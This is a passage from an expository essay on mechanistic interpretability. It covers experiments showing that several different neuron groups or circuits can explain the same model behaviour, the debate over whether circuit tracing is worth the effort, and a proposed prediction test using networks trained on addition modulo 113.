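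Yavuz used three smaller models and questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set their activity to what it was when the model answered only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the first-step answer more probable than the correct final answer in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and question, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

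Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that reversed the preference had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each reverse the preference.

These alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer's lead was below 4 points, but in only 4 of 13 where it was larger. The study is small, and Yavuz, who chose the 4-point cut-off after seeing some of the data, calls the analysis exploratory.

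Arithmetic could explain much of this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by half a point. If the lead is 2 points, any five neurons can reverse it, and the 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If the lead is 4 points, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must share at least six. The neurons work the same way in both cases, so whether a group looks unique can depend on the size of the lead.

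Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without explaining much. In a model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity from a different capital question also had almost no effect, because it hardly varied between questions. The neurons contributed to the right answer, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

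### A more abstract explanation or a stricter test

If many circuits do the same job, the explanation may be more abstract than a list of connections. This fits the Pythia results well, because the circuits differ in their connections but appear to share a method of copying. The addition networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained similarly shared an algorithm but differed in its components.

However, a more abstract description does not guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues found that two different algorithms matched the same network perfectly, so a researcher who ignored the connections and looked only for the algorithm would still have had to choose between them.

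The alternatives may instead show that the criteria for a circuit are too weak. The three connections in GPT-2 passed a test that required only a choice between two names. Chen and colleagues also compared two standards using another extraction method. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

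Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to connections that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task. They may be right, but a circuit that ranks "Mary" above "John" while assigning nonsensical probabilities to every other word poorly explains how the model arrives at "Mary".

The way researchers run a circuit also affects its measured accuracy. They often keep every outgoing connection from its components, including connections that the extraction program rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 percentage points, so an incomplete circuit can look almost perfect.

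Choosing the smallest circuit would not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest a stricter standard that requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out.

Weak criteria probably account for many of the alternatives, since a more demanding test made the circuits in GPT-2 more alike, but are unlikely to account for all of them. An overlap of 34% is still low, and the Pythia circuits differed even though the program compared the model's probabilities for every word. A shared algorithm is the better explanation for those circuits.

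Some models may also have several independent routes to an answer. To find out, researchers could remove two circuits for the same task from the complete model, first separately and then together.

### Whether circuit tracing is worth the effort

Researchers also disagree about whether this work is useful. In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and blamed a flawed assumption underlying the field. Rabiza has milder doubts about taking large networks apart.

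Hendrycks and Hiscott open their essay with a decision that Google DeepMind announced in March 2025. The newsletter version says the company gave mechanistic interpretability a lower priority, but the version on the AI Frontiers website says this only of sparse autoencoders, networks that try to break a model's activity down into a small number of features at a time. The difference matters because disappointment with one tool is weak evidence against the whole field. The studies of GPT-2 and Pythia found their circuits without sparse autoencoders, and nobody yet knows whether circuits made of features would be closer to unique.

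The claim that the field has provided no insight is too strong if it covers small networks and individual weaknesses. Researchers have traced how a small network adds, and have found neurons that help explain CLIP's mistake about the apple. The claim is more plausible if it means that nobody has explained most of what a large language model does.

The essay responds to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had called for more interpretability research a month earlier and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Amodei says this research could let companies use models for decisions that the law requires to be explainable, which rules out opaque models. It could also help explain patterns that models find in DNA and protein sequences but scientists struggle to understand, and it might help people judge whether an AI system is sentient.

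Only some of these uses need a unique circuit. A biologist who learns from a model that a certain stretch of DNA matters can test this in the laboratory, so it makes little difference which of several circuits led to the idea. But if a bank's model refuses someone a loan, and two circuits both reproduce the refusal, one relying on the applicant's income and the other on their address, the bank has not explained its decision by reporting only one of them.

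Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which several explanations are acceptable if they help people predict or control the network. By that standard, critics and supporters of circuit tracing could settle part of their dispute by comparing it with simpler methods on the same practical problem. Besides being accurate, the circuit would have to lead to better predictions or repairs than testing the model's behaviour.

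### A prediction that needs a circuit

A principle that applies equally to two networks cannot explain why they behave differently. A circuit explanation would do what such a principle cannot if it predicted a difference in the networks' behavior before anyone observed it.

Addition modulo 113 offers a simple test. Suppose researchers train two networks that use waves, and then remove all the frequencies except k = 14 from one and k = 35 from the other. They also add a little random noise to the scores. In each network, an answer that is wrong by d has a score proportional to

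cos(2πkd/113)

The most likely wrong answers should be those off by an amount d for which kd is just above or below a multiple of 113. The first network, with k = 14, should therefore tend to miss by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one less than 113. The second, with k = 35, should tend to miss by 42, because 35 × 42 = 1,470, which is one more than 13 × 113.

The theorem about margins applies equally to both networks, so researchers cannot use it alone to predict which one will make which mistake. They also have to examine the network's components, even if, as a proponent of principles could argue, they need only one number from them.

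A correct prediction alone would not show that the researchers had found the right circuit, because rival circuits might produce the same result. Both the "clock" and the "pizza" accounts of the middle step predict errors of 8 and 42, but they differ on which sums the networks will get wrong most often. In a pizza, the vector sum of the two points is shorter when they are further apart, so noise should cause more errors for those pairs, whereas in a clock the distance between the points should make no difference.
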